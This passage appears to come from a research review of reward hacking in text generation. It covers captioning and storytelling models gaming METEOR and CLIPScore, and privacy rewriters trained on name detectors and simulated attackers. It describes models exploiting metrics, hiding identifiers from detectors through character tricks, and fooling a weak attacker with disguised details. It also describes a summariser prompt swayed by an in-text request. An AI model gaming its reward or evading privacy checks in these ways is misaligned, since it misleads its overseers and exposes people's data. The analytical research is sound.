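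For CommonGen, Ramamurthy and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of sentences, trained a reward model on 417 such pairs, and added its score to METEOR. People then preferred sentences from the model trained on the combined reward in 682 cases and from the METEOR-only model in 587, or about 54% to 46%. METEOR alone therefore did not perform much worse on this task once the model had a good starting point.

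Ramamurthy and colleagues tested removing the KL penalty in an experiment that used a sentiment classifier's score as the reward instead of METEOR. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Removing the penalty raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84 but made the text less natural. The model learned to add phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what the review had said. This is good evidence that the penalty restrains exploitation in general, but it does not show how much of the restraint in the METEOR experiments came from the penalty.

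### Repairing the metric

The simplest fix is to change the formula, as the designers of CIDEr-D did, but designers can only block the tricks they have thought of. For example, a penalty for excessive length would not have stopped the METEOR nonsense, because that passage is shorter than the reference story in the calculation above.

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a learned scorer. Their method, AREL, alternates between training two networks, the scorer and the storyteller. The scorer learns to give high scores to human-written stories and low scores to the storyteller's latest output, and the storyteller then learns to raise its score. If the storyteller starts using a trick, examples of it soon enter the scorer's training data as text to score low. The scorer also receives the photos, which METEOR does not use.

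AREL scored only slightly higher than the imitation-trained model on automatic metrics, with METEOR rising from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4. Human judges saw a much larger improvement. They mistook AREL's stories for the human-written ones in 38.4% of cases, against 22.4% for the imitation model. When comparing the two models' stories directly for relevance to the photos, they preferred AREL's in 61.7% of judgments and the imitation model's in 25.1%, with the rest tied. AREL's lead was even larger for coherence and expressive language.

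Most of this improvement probably comes from updating the scorer during training, not from AREL's particular mathematics. A standard adversarial method, which also trains a scorer alongside the story-writing model, reached 34.3% on the test of whether people mistook its stories for human ones. Neither method checks facts directly. A scorer trained to recognise human-written text might give a high score to a convincing but false summary, unless it also learned to compare the summary with the article.

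In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) exploited a metric to find its faults and then repaired them. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Ma and colleagues studied metrics that use a neural network to compare a caption directly with the image, without any reference text. These metrics agree well with human judges on ordinary captions.

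Ma and colleagues first trained a captioning model by imitation, then trained copies of it on five of these metrics. Every metric rose, but almost all of the new captions had become repetitive or incoherent. One reads "a dog laying on a rug with a white ball with a white ball" and continues in the same way. CIDEr fell from 110.5 to between 35.0 and 68.4, depending on the reward. (CIDEr scores run much higher here than for stories because different people's captions for a photo resemble each other.)

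METEOR was a poor check on this failure. For a model trained on CLIPScore, one of the five image-based metrics, and never on METEOR, the METEOR score fell only from 27.4 to 27.3, while the CIDEr score fell by more than half. A caption that mentions the white ball three times still contains most of the words that count toward its METEOR score, and the repetition lowers that score only slightly.

To repair CLIPScore, Ma and colleagues retrained it on 113,287 images, each with one human caption as a good example and one caption from an exploiting model as a bad example. They then trained a new captioning model on the repaired metric. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, rated the new model's captions 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of the original imitation-trained model, and about 19 to 29 points higher than those of the models trained on the unrepaired metrics.

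The bad examples were essential to the repair. Ma and colleagues also retrained CLIPScore on the human captions alone, and this version agreed with human ratings slightly better than the repaired one, with a correlation of 57.4 against 56.3. Anyone choosing a reward by its agreement with people on ordinary captions would therefore have picked it. But it was the wrong choice. A model trained on it described a cutting board with a long string of the word "wooden". On a test that mixed human captions with flawed ones, it gave a human caption the top score 56% of the time, compared with 97% for the repaired metric.

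The evidence for the repair is limited, because GPT-4V did all the quality ratings and its instructions mentioned repetition. Ma and colleagues also went through the cycle only once. Training harder on the repaired metric might expose new faults, which would require more bad examples. AREL avoids this problem by updating its scorer throughout training, but this requires running two training processes and keeping them in balance.

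### Metric rewards in 2026

Researchers still train on automatic metrics. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used them to stop a captioning model from mentioning objects that are not in the image (*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*). They started from InstructBLIP, a large pre-trained model that takes images and text. In one example, it had added a snowboarder, spectators and a chairlift to its caption for a picture of a lone skier.

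CHAIR, the obvious choice of reward, measures the share of objects in a caption that are absent from the image. Nguyen and colleagues rejected it as the sole reward because a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects, a weakness that name detectors share. Suppose an image contains five objects. A caption that names three of them plus one that isn't there has an error rate of 25%, while a caption that names only one object, correctly, has an error rate of zero.

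Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed a score that also counts how many of the image's objects the caption covers. It builds on F1, a standard average of precision and recall. In the example above, the longer caption has an F1 of 0.67 and the one-object caption has 0.33, so deleting objects lowers the score. They combined this score with a KL penalty and trained only a small add-on, with less than 0.01% as many weights as the model, while the model itself stayed frozen. Both the penalty and the add-on's small size limit how far the model's writing can change.

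The paper reports that hallucinated objects fell by up to 41% on COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photos, and by up to 29% on another image collection. It also reports that adding METEOR and BERTScore to the reward can improve the captions further. METEOR has a much smaller role here than in the storytelling experiment, because the object score already penalises captions that ignore the image.

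The object score also doesn't cover phrases that name no object. After training, the model's caption for the skier no longer mentions the invented snowboarder, but it ends by describing a "serene and focused atmosphere", which cannot count as a hallucination whether or not it suits the picture. One caption doesn't establish a pattern, but vague filler is an obvious thing to look for in a model trained on this score.

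### When collapse appeared

Models collapsed severely in experiments where the metric supplied the whole reward and the published training method included no KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Wang's METEOR and ROUGE storytelling models and Ma's captioning models all fit this description. Ma's models had learned to write normal captions before reinforcement learning began, but they still ended up repeating themselves.

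A KL penalty was not enough either, as the CommonGen sentences show. The METEOR-trained models that kept writing well had both a KL penalty and a reference policy that could already do the task. Their METEOR scores also rose much less, by about 2% in Ramamurthy's summariser after imitation, compared with almost 16% in Wang's storyteller. The restraints may have worked largely by limiting how much the models optimised METEOR.

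These comparisons cannot separate the causes, because Ramamurthy and colleagues used a larger, pre-trained model, a newer algorithm and a task where genuine improvement was possible, and any of these might have helped. Nobody in these experiments trained the same summariser on METEOR with and without a KL penalty, which would be the most direct test.

The conditions that prevented nonsense did not guarantee accuracy. When T5 went straight to METEOR training, it stayed fluent and improved on every overlap metric, but its factual consistency score fell by about a fifth. A pre-trained summariser with a KL penalty is therefore more likely to exploit METEOR with fluent summaries that misreport the article than with strings of function words. A developer who checked only for repetition or gibberish would miss those summaries.

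## What a name detector measures and how that differs from privacy

A privacy filter, like a summariser, can produce fluent text that fails at its task. Its reward falls with each name the detector marks, but the patient's neighbours may still be able to identify the patient from a document with no marked names.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector compares each word of the document with a stored list of first names and surnames, and returns the matches and their positions. It misses any name that isn't on the list, including misspellings, and it marks ordinary words that double as names, such as "rose" or "may". For identifiers with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, developers write patterns instead of lists. Hsu and Berlin (2026) note in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that hand-written rules can flag too much harmless text and generalise poorly.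 Their detector, built at Cisco, covers 12 kinds of structured identifier but not names, which have no fixed format.

A trained tagger is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to classify every piece of a text. One current example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists its eight categories, which include private persons, private addresses and passwords. For each piece of text, the network scores 33 possible labels: the beginning, middle or end of an item in each category, a complete one-piece item in each category, and ordinary text. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that an item cannot end before it begins. Given "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the software returns the position and category of the name and the address, and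 a copy of the sentence with placeholders in their place.

The third option is to ask a general language model to list every name in the document. An ordinary program then searches the text for each listed name. A language model can use context and general knowledge, but it costs more to run and sometimes lists names that don't occur in the text. Some tools combine methods. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, uses both patterns and a trained tagger.

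### From marks to a reward

None of these detectors measures privacy on a scale. Developers get a number by counting the marks and subtracting them from a score for usefulness:

reward = usefulness − λ × names flagged

Usefulness is a score between 0 and 1 from another program, and λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted from it for each flagged name. With λ = 0.1, a note with a usefulness of 0.9 and three flagged names gets a reward of 0.6. The model can raise this to 0.9 by removing the names, if the note stays equally useful without them, or by changing the names until the detector stops flagging them.

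The average penalty for keeping a name depends on how often the detector catches it. If the detector catches one kind of name in 97% of contexts and another in 12%, the average penalties are 0.97λ and 0.12λ. With λ = 1, removing a name that adds 0.2 to the usefulness score raises the total score only if the name is the easily detected kind.

### Precision, recall and published error rates

Researchers describe a detector's errors with precision and recall, the same two quantities that METEOR combines for word matches. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) gives the definitions for this task:

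Precision = correct marks / all marks

Recall = correct marks / all real identifiers in the text

Suppose a note contains 10 names, and the detector marks 12 items as names, 9 of them correctly. Its recall is 0.9 because it misses one name, and its precision is 0.75 because three of the items it marks are not names. F1, which averages the two, is 0.82.

Even high recall can leave many documents exposed, because a single missed mention is enough to reveal the patient's name. If a detector catches 95% of mentions and a note names the patient 20 times, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

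Published error rates vary widely with the test. The company blog Grepture reports that Privacy Filter has a precision of 94% and a recall of 98% on a public set of synthetic texts. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the same model on 32 sets without further training and reports much lower figures on most of them. The table shows results for four of these sets, covering all kinds of personal data.

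| English test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic texts | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Customer support messages | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Financial documents | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Synthetic medical consultations | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Names were much harder to detect than email addresses in the customer support messages, with an F1 of 0.39 against 0.98, but they were the easiest category in the financial documents, with an F1 of 0.80. On the medical texts, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, did better than Privacy Filter, with a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.70, while Presidio had an F1 of 0.27.

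Some of these errors are disagreements about what to mark. According to Hsu and Berlin, the medical test set counts an identifier only if it refers to the author of the text, so marking a doctor's name is a false alarm. Uppala also required exact boundaries. A detector that marks "Dr Ben Morgan" where the answer key has "Ben Morgan" gets one false alarm and one miss, even though a filter using its output would remove the name.

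*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.59 on the synthetic samples that come with Privacy Filter's software. Developers who want to use a detector as a reward therefore need to measure its errors on their own documents, using their own definition of a name.

### Names that detectors miss

Some names are easy to mistake for something else. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into two-sentence texts where the name could refer to either a person or a thing. In one example, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and suspects that the culprit has left. Adomite is a real surname,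 but popular language models classified it as a substance, probably because it resembles adamite, a mineral.

The test had about 60,000 cases, with five texts for each type of name. Pham and colleagues ran it on 12 language models, a trained tagger called Flair and a commercial tool called PrivateAI. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names. The table shows the recall of six of these detectors.

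| Detector | Popular names | All ambiguous names | Names resembling minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.996 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.981 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Flair | 0.965 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| PrivateAI | 0.995 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Eleven of the 12 language models had lower recall on the ambiguous names. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model that often invented names and missed more of the popular names than any other detector. The models tended to label names resembling organisations as organisations, and they often omitted names resembling minerals. A filter that also removes organisations would still delete a mislabelled name, but a reward that counts only personal names would not penalise either error.

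The test is deliberately hard. When Pham and colleagues asked volunteers about some of the names that models often got wrong, they recognised 66% as people, compared with 97% of ordinary names. The volunteers also mistook 40% of the non-human names for people. Newer models do better. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 for two Gemini 3.0 models, with no false alarms. But a training run may need to check millions of outputs, which gives developers a reason to use a smaller, cheaper detector.

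Language models can also wrongly treat part of a document as an instruction. Pham and colleagues showed this with Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise how people use its Claude models without exposing anyone's identity. They ran Clio's published prompts on simulated conversations in which a user wanted a text paraphrased. When the user also asked to keep an ambiguous name "intact", the share of summaries containing the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The same request made no difference for popular names, which appeared in about 7.6% of summaries either way, mostly because names such as Austin and Virginia are also places.

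Detectors also miss some groups' names more often than others'. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) compared tools for removing names from clinical records, using 16 sets of names associated with different demographic groups. Commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had higher recall for names associated with white and Hispanic people than for names associated with Black and Asian people. Rarity alone does not explain the gap, because average recall across all the tools was higher for the least popular names associated with white people than for more popular names associated with Asian people. A model trained against such a detector would be penalized less often for leaving in the names that the detector tends to miss, so it might learn to protect some patients less well than others.

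Small changes to the text can also hide an identifier. In *BodhiPromptShield*, a preprint about filtering personal data out of prompts to AI agents, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) altered identifiers that their detectors had caught, using eight kinds of change. Inserting invisible characters hid 99.7% of them from a rule-based detector. A trained detector resisted six of the eight changes almost completely, but swapping capital and lower-case letters hid 18% of the identifiers, and writing digits as words hid 28%. During training, a policy can produce such forms by chance, and the reward then makes them more common.

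### Harmless text that detectors remove

False alarms reward the model for deleting content that identifies nobody. When the detector marks "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" as a name, a rewritten note scores higher if it leaves out the diagnosis. Developers can weaken this incentive by lowering λ, but that also reduces the penalty for keeping real names.

Ma, Wu and Yan measured both kinds of error on 300 synthetic documents and on records of 493 tasks that AI agents carried out. For each method, the table shows the share of identifiers (names, email addresses and identifying numbers) that remained readable and the share of harmless text that survived.

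| Method | Documents: identifiers left | Documents: harmless text kept | Agent tasks: identifiers left | Agent tasks: harmless text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4% | 98% | 11.8% | 99% |
| Masking capitalised words | 87.0% | 82% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Presidio | 52.2% | 97% | 8.9% | 93% |
| Rules and a tagger, with invented replacements | 46.7% | 95% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Small language model asked to rewrite the text | 22.1% | 94% | 60.3% | 93% |
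| BodhiPromptShield with a trained detector | 7.4% | 80% | 1.8% | 75% |

On the documents, BodhiPromptShield left far fewer identifiers than any other method in the table, but it removed a fifth of the harmless text. On the agent tasks, combining rules and a tagger left slightly fewer identifiers than BodhiPromptShield and kept much more of the text, probably because most of those identifiers had regular forms. Deleting more text does not guarantee better protection. Masking capitalised words removed 18% of the harmless text in the documents but still left 87% of the identifiers.

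A detector may also perform badly on a subject its designers did not have in mind. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio removed too much from tutoring conversations because it mistook mathematical notation for sensitive identifiers. Language models matched Presidio's recall with far fewer false alarms. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the highest precision, 0.93, when its instructions explained the mathematical context.

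### Identifying someone without a name

A perfect name detector would still miss much of what reveals a person's identity. Direct identifiers, such as full names and email addresses, identify a person on their own. Quasi-identifiers, such as jobs, towns and ages, can single a person out when several are combined. For example, a town and an occupation may each apply to thousands of people, but only one person may fit both.

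Suppose a medical note is about Nora Quinlan, "the only cardiologist in Dunmore". The designers want a version that researchers can use without learning who she is. The table gives the reward for four versions of the note, with λ = 1 and a usefulness score that measures how much of the content remains.

| Version | Usefulness | Names flagged | Reward | Could a local reader identify her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
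| Nora Quinlan, the only cardiologist in Dunmore | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Patient 1, the only cardiologist in Dunmore | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| A doctor in a small town | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Probably not |
| Empty text | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The second version gets the highest reward, although anyone in Dunmore could identify her from it. The intended version, "a doctor in a small town", gets less because it loses 30% of the useful content. The usefulness score works against privacy here by rewarding the model for keeping the details that identify her.

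Raising λ cannot fix this. Neither rewrite contains a flagged name, so the second version scores 0.3 higher than the third at any λ. Lowering λ below 0.3 makes things worse, because even the original note, with her full name, then scores higher than the intended version.

The reward needs another term that measures the risk of identification. Suppose an attacker always identifies her from the second version but identifies her from the third only one time in ten. If the penalty for a successful attack is 0.5, the second version scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the third, which is the intended version, scores 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The third scores higher with any penalty above one third. But the attacker's success rate is also a proxy metric, and models trained on such scores can exploit the attacker's weaknesses.

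Adding job titles and towns to the detector's categories would help with this note, but no list can cover every revealing detail. In another note, the clue might be a rare hobby or a car accident that made the local news. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that "secrets have no borders" in language, because context determines whether a detail is private. Removing every detail that might be private could leave almost no text.

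### What re-identification experiments found

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could learn from text after a tool had removed its obvious identifiers. The text came from patient descriptions in medical exam questions and real conversations between people and a chatbot. A language model split each original record into single facts. The simulated attacker knew three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded, and searched the filtered records for the one that matched them best. The same language model then judged how many of the original record's facts the attacker could find in the matched one.

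The table shows results for the patient descriptions. Diagnostic accuracy is how often a language model answered the exam question correctly using the filtered description.

| Treatment of the text | Attacker finds the right record | Information still available | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal data | 79% | 74% | 67% |
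| Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o to block guesses about the person | 54% | 47% | 62% |

The Azure tool removed names, addresses and dates but left medical and social histories, so the attacker still found the right record in 79% of cases. The tool reduced the risk somewhat and barely lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's rewrites protected the records better but lost more of the information needed to answer the questions.

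Untouched text scored only 85% on this measure, so the 74% figure represents a drop of 11 percentage points. The measure also counts every fact equally, including symptoms and test results that researchers would want to keep. The linking result is better evidence of a privacy failure, though the attacker started with three true facts about someone whose record was certain to be in the data. The patients were also characters in exam questions, so the experiment only simulated re-identification.

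A word-overlap metric would have hidden most of the problem. Xin and colleagues repeated the analysis using ROUGE both to find the matching record and to measure how much of the original text remained. On this measure, where 1 means complete protection, the Azure output scored 0.73, compared with 0.26 on the measure based on meaning. The unfiltered text scored 0.71 because the attacker's reworded facts shared few words with it.

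Famous people are even harder to hide. In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) filtered celebrity biographies with the Azure tool, and a language model still identified 78% of the people described. Celebrities are close to a worst case because language models learn a great deal about them in training, so the result does not show that a model could identify an ordinary patient as easily.

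Ma, Wu and Yan found more benefit from removing identifiers. They had a reader judge whether a particular sensitive fact could still be learned or confidently inferred from text from the agent tasks, without knowing which method had produced the text. The reader judged that it could in 100% of examples without filtering, 53% with Presidio and 35% with the detector they trained. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 17 examples per method. The reader was one of the researchers, but an outside reader who judged all the examples independently mostly agreed.

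In another test, a simulated attacker was given four candidates of the same kind and had to choose the value that the detector had removed. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing identifiers therefore made facts harder to learn, but the remaining text still contained strong clues.

### When a name filter is enough

Removing names is enough for some purposes. A company may want customers' names out of its error logs so that engineers don't see them by accident. For a goal like this, the second version of the cardiologist's note would be the right output, and its reward of 1.0 would be correct. The main concerns would be names the detector misses and harmless text it flags. Developers can estimate how often each happens by checking a sample by hand.

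A name filter is also a sound first layer when the goal is broader. It stops people from finding a record by searching for a name, and the Azure and Presidio results suggest it makes identification or inference somewhat harder. De Bourcy and colleagues recommend Privacy Filter as one layer among several. They say it is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and advise keeping human review for medical and legal documents.

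This defence is strongest when the filter runs on text that people wrote without trying to get past it. A model trained to rewrite documents for a higher reward produces different text, so recall measured on ordinary notes may overstate how many names the detector will catch in the model's output.

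## What happened when models were trained on privacy scores

Researchers have also trained models against a simulated attacker, a language model that guesses facts about a text's author. The trained model may learn to defeat only that attacker.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a model this way and tested which parts of the reward it needed. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run locally, so users would not have to send private text to an outside company. The training texts came from SynthPAI, a collection of invented online comments labelled with eight facts about their imaginary authors: age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. The evidence in *GRASP* therefore concerns attributes that an attacker infers, not names.

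By imitating examples from GPT-4o, the model first learned to rewrite comments, guess the author's attributes, and judge how useful a rewrite was. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh then froze one copy and trained another with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight rewrites for each. The frozen copy served as the attacker, the judge of usefulness, and the reference policy for the KL penalty.

### How GRASP scores a rewrite

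The attacker guesses each target attribute and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The privacy score is:

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed confidently) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of those guesses)

If the attacker makes no confident guess, the privacy score is 1. The judge scores the rewrite for readability, for keeping the original meaning and for adding no invented content, and the average of the three is the usefulness score. The reward combines the two:

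reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness

This formula applies only if usefulness is at least 0.55 and the rewrite has between half and twice as many words as the original. Any other rewrite gets −1.

Suppose an attacker is looking for four attributes. A rewrite with a usefulness of 0.9 leaves two of them guessable, with an average confidence of 0.8. Its privacy score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41, and its reward is 0.459. A rewrite that lowers the confidence to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.513, even though the attacker still guesses both attributes.

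Usefulness has little influence on the overall score above the 0.55 limit. A fall in usefulness from 1.0 to 0.55 lowers the score by only 0.045, while hiding one more of the four attributes raises it by about 0.16, not counting any change in confidence. The limit is therefore the main protection for the content.

### The version that stopped hiding anything

To find out what each part of the reward did, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh retrained the model with one part removed or changed at a time. They tested each version on a main set of 723 comments by authors whose profiles they had kept out of training, and on a hard set of 500 texts that reveal personal details mostly through context. The model rewrote each text in rounds, with each new round starting from the previous output.

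GLM-5, a Zhipu AI model that was not used in training, then tried to infer the attributes and also scored usefulness. The table shows the results after three rounds.

| Version | Main set: attacker correct | Main set: usefulness | Hard set: attacker correct | Hard set: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Imitation only | 38.8% | 0.91 | 56.4% | 0.92 |
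| Full GRASP | 23.4% | 0.73 | 37.7% | 0.77 |
| No confidence term | 64.3% | 0.99 | 77.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty only for correct guesses | 25.2% | 0.75 | 39.5% | 0.78 |
| No lower limit on usefulness | 21.5% | 0.65 | 31.3% | 0.68 |
| No attacker feedback before each rewrite | 23.9% | 0.69 | 35.6% | 0.72 |

Without the confidence term, the model almost stopped hiding information. GLM-5 was right about as often as it was on the original comments, and usefulness was nearly perfect, which suggests that the model made very few changes.

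Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh explain that many rewrites in a group expose the same number of attributes, so their scores tie and give GRPO no training signal. That would explain why the model failed to improve, but not why it got much worse than the imitation-trained model it started from.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain the rest. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight rewrites tie on privacy, training favours the ones that score highest on usefulness. A usefulness gap of 0.1 changes the reward by 0.01, but the division makes this small difference count as much as a large one would. A near-copy of the original gets the highest usefulness score and never falls below the limit, so training would push the model towards copying.

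### Disguises that fool a weaker attacker

In another version, the reward penalised only the attacker's correct guesses. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that the model learned to keep a revealing detail but reword it just enough to make the frozen attacker guess wrong. For instance, a reworded remark about marking homework might lead a weak attacker to guess that the author is a parent, while a stronger one would still recognise a teacher. This raises the training score but doesn't protect the author from the stronger attacker.

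The full reward penalises every confident guess, right or wrong, so misleading the attacker brings no benefit. But if the frozen attacker labels everyone who writes about football as a man, the reward also encourages the model to remove football from a woman's comment, even though the label is wrong.

The evidence that this change mattered is weaker than it looks in the paper's main ablation table. The table gives GLM-5's accuracy on the hard set as 43.0% for the version that penalises only correct guesses and 37.7% for full GRASP. But it uses the round with the best overall score for each version, which is round two for the first and round three for the second. Compared at the same round, the figures are 43.0% and 43.6% after two rounds, and 39.5% and 37.7% after three.

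The paper also gives two different figures for full GRASP on the hard set after two rounds, 37.9% in the comparison with other systems and 43.6% in the ablation. This gap is about three times the third-round difference between the two rewards, so that smaller difference could easily be noise.

A direct test would compare how often the frozen attacker and GLM-5 succeed on the same rewrites. If the model had learned disguises, the frozen attacker would fail on many texts where GLM-5 succeeded. The ablation results include only GLM-5's accuracy. Disguise is a plausible way to exploit this reward, but these figures don't show that it made much difference to privacy.

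Before each rewrite, the full model receives a list of what an attacker can still guess. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that removing this list weakened privacy on both sets, but they again compare different rounds. After three rounds, the version without the list protected privacy almost as well as the full model on the main set and slightly better on the hard set. Its rewrites were less useful, so the list may mainly help the model avoid unnecessary changes.

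### Why the limits do not guarantee a faithful text

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh added the length limits because without them the model produced nearly empty rewrites, which reveal nothing. They give no ablation figures for the limits.

Length limits are needed even with a lower limit on usefulness, because a short, bland sentence could pass the lower limit. A perfectly readable sentence that adds nothing false but keeps none of the original meaning would score 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. The length limits block very short texts of this kind, but a bland text of normal length could still pass.

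Removing the usefulness limit improved privacy but reduced content. Full GRASP lost content in the same way, but more slowly. In the comparison with other systems, GLM-5's accuracy on the main set fell to its lowest point, 19.5%, after four rounds. Readability was still 0.98, but the score for keeping the original meaning had fallen to 0.42. The average usefulness of 0.68 therefore understates how much meaning was lost.

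GRASP's final rewrite of the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" was "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh present this as a success because the sentence is natural and no longer suggests a low income. But it also turns a statement about one person's finances into a general remark about housing, so someone studying the cost of living could learn nothing from it.

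### Results against attackers outside training

Despite these problems, GRASP did make attributes harder for other attackers to infer. At the round with the best balance between privacy and usefulness, GLM-5's accuracy on the main set fell from 62.0% to 26.0%. SEAL, an earlier system that learned from the same GPT-4o examples without this kind of reinforcement learning, reduced it to 26.2%, with slightly lower usefulness. At each system's most private round, GLM-5 was right 19.5% of the time for GRASP and 24.4% for SEAL. On the hard set, the figures were 33.2% and 36.9%.

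Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh repeated the comparison with two more models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, as attackers and judges. GRASP scored better overall than SEAL on each set with both models. This is good evidence that GRASP learned more than how to fool its frozen attacker. However, these attackers were general-purpose models following a prompt. An attacker trained on GRASP's rewrites might learn to recognise patterns in them and do better.

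The protection was also uneven. On the main set, GLM-5's accuracy fell from 47% to 5% for location but rose from 56% to 61% for income. It also rose for place of birth, though that figure jumped between 12.5% and 50% from round to round, which suggests that very few comments had this label.

### Three other ways to optimise privacy

Other researchers have optimised different privacy scores. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (*RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, 2025) trained a rewriting model partly on a detector of names and places. Hui, Dong and colleagues (*Privacy-R1*, previously called PrivacyPAD, 2025) trained a small network to choose which sentences of a question to send to an outside language model. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (*Adaptive Text Anonymization*, 2026) optimised the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged.

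The table shows what each privacy score covers and whether the final test included a held-out check, without which a privacy claim is weak.

| Work | What the privacy score covers | Final privacy test |
|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | Inferred attributes | Three attackers that played no part in training |
| Shi and colleagues | Names and other entities, and writing style | The training measure for entities; separate classifiers for authorship and gender |
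| Hui and colleagues | Listed identifiers, including names | The training measure |
| Loiseau and colleagues | Explicit identifiers, identity, inferred attributes or writing style, depending on the task | The same measures and evaluator on new texts; a small human study on two tasks |

### A penalty for repeated names

Of these rewards, Shi and colleagues' is the closest to the name-detector reward. A detector marks people, places, organisations and products in the original and the rewrite. The penalty is the share of the original's marked items that the detector finds in the rewrite. If it marks four items in a restaurant review and finds one of them in the rewrite, the penalty is one quarter. Four other terms reward similar meaning, similar length, correct format and suitable style.

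After training, the model kept 8% of the marked items in Yelp reviews, compared with 21% to 80% for three other rewriting systems. But this percentage has the same formula as the training penalty, so it shows only that the model rarely repeated names in a way the detector could catch.

Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training for using certain names in its reasoning. They found that the model used those names less often, but its reasoning still contained the information the names had carried. The same happened with names that were never penalised.

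Shi and colleagues have better evidence about writing style. They trained a separate classifier to identify which of ten people had written a review. With their system, the classifier's F1 was 0.51 on Yelp and 0.49 on film reviews, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 with the other systems. This is a real improvement, but random guessing among ten people would score about 0.1.

Only part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which lowered F1 on Yelp from 0.75 for the untrained model's rewrites to 0.62. The rest came from adding a memory of earlier outputs, a written reasoning step and information about style in the prompt.

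The paper is also unclear about which attack the classifier represents. One passage describes training it on rewritten texts and testing it on originals, while another describes testing it on rewritten texts.

For Twitter posts, the classifier predicted the author's gender instead, with an F1 of 0.36. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on a balanced set, so this one learned almost nothing about gender from the text.

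In one example, a rewrite avoids the entity penalty but still damages the content. The original review recommends a bar in Old Metairie to people who miss their "nasty days" at a rougher bar. The rewrite moves the bar to an invented "Oakwood district" and recommends it to people who want refined surroundings. The new place name isn't penalized because it doesn't appear in the original. The rewrites' average similarity score of 0.92 on Yelp evidently doesn't rule out changes like this.

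### Privacy as a price worth paying

Hui and colleagues dealt with a different problem. A user may want help from a powerful outside model without sending it private details. Their system splits the user's question into sentences and sends each one either to that model or to a weaker local one. The local model then combines the answers. The reward is:

reward = answer quality − 5 × (share of identifiers sent)²

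Answer quality is 1 if a language model judges the answer at least as good as the outside model's answer to the full question, and 0 otherwise. Sending identifiers raises the reward if it turns a failing answer into a passing one and the share sent is below √(1/5), or about 45%. The designers therefore allow the system to give up some privacy for a better answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the network learned a cautious rule that keeps every sentence with an identifier on the local model. On medical questions, with Qwen2-7B as the local model, it sent 3% of identifiers to the outside model, and 71% of its answers passed. After reinforcement learning, it sent 12% of identifiers, and 88% of its answers passed. Reinforcement learning therefore made privacy worse than it was under the simple rule, though this isn't exploitation, since the formula explicitly permits trading privacy for better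 answers.

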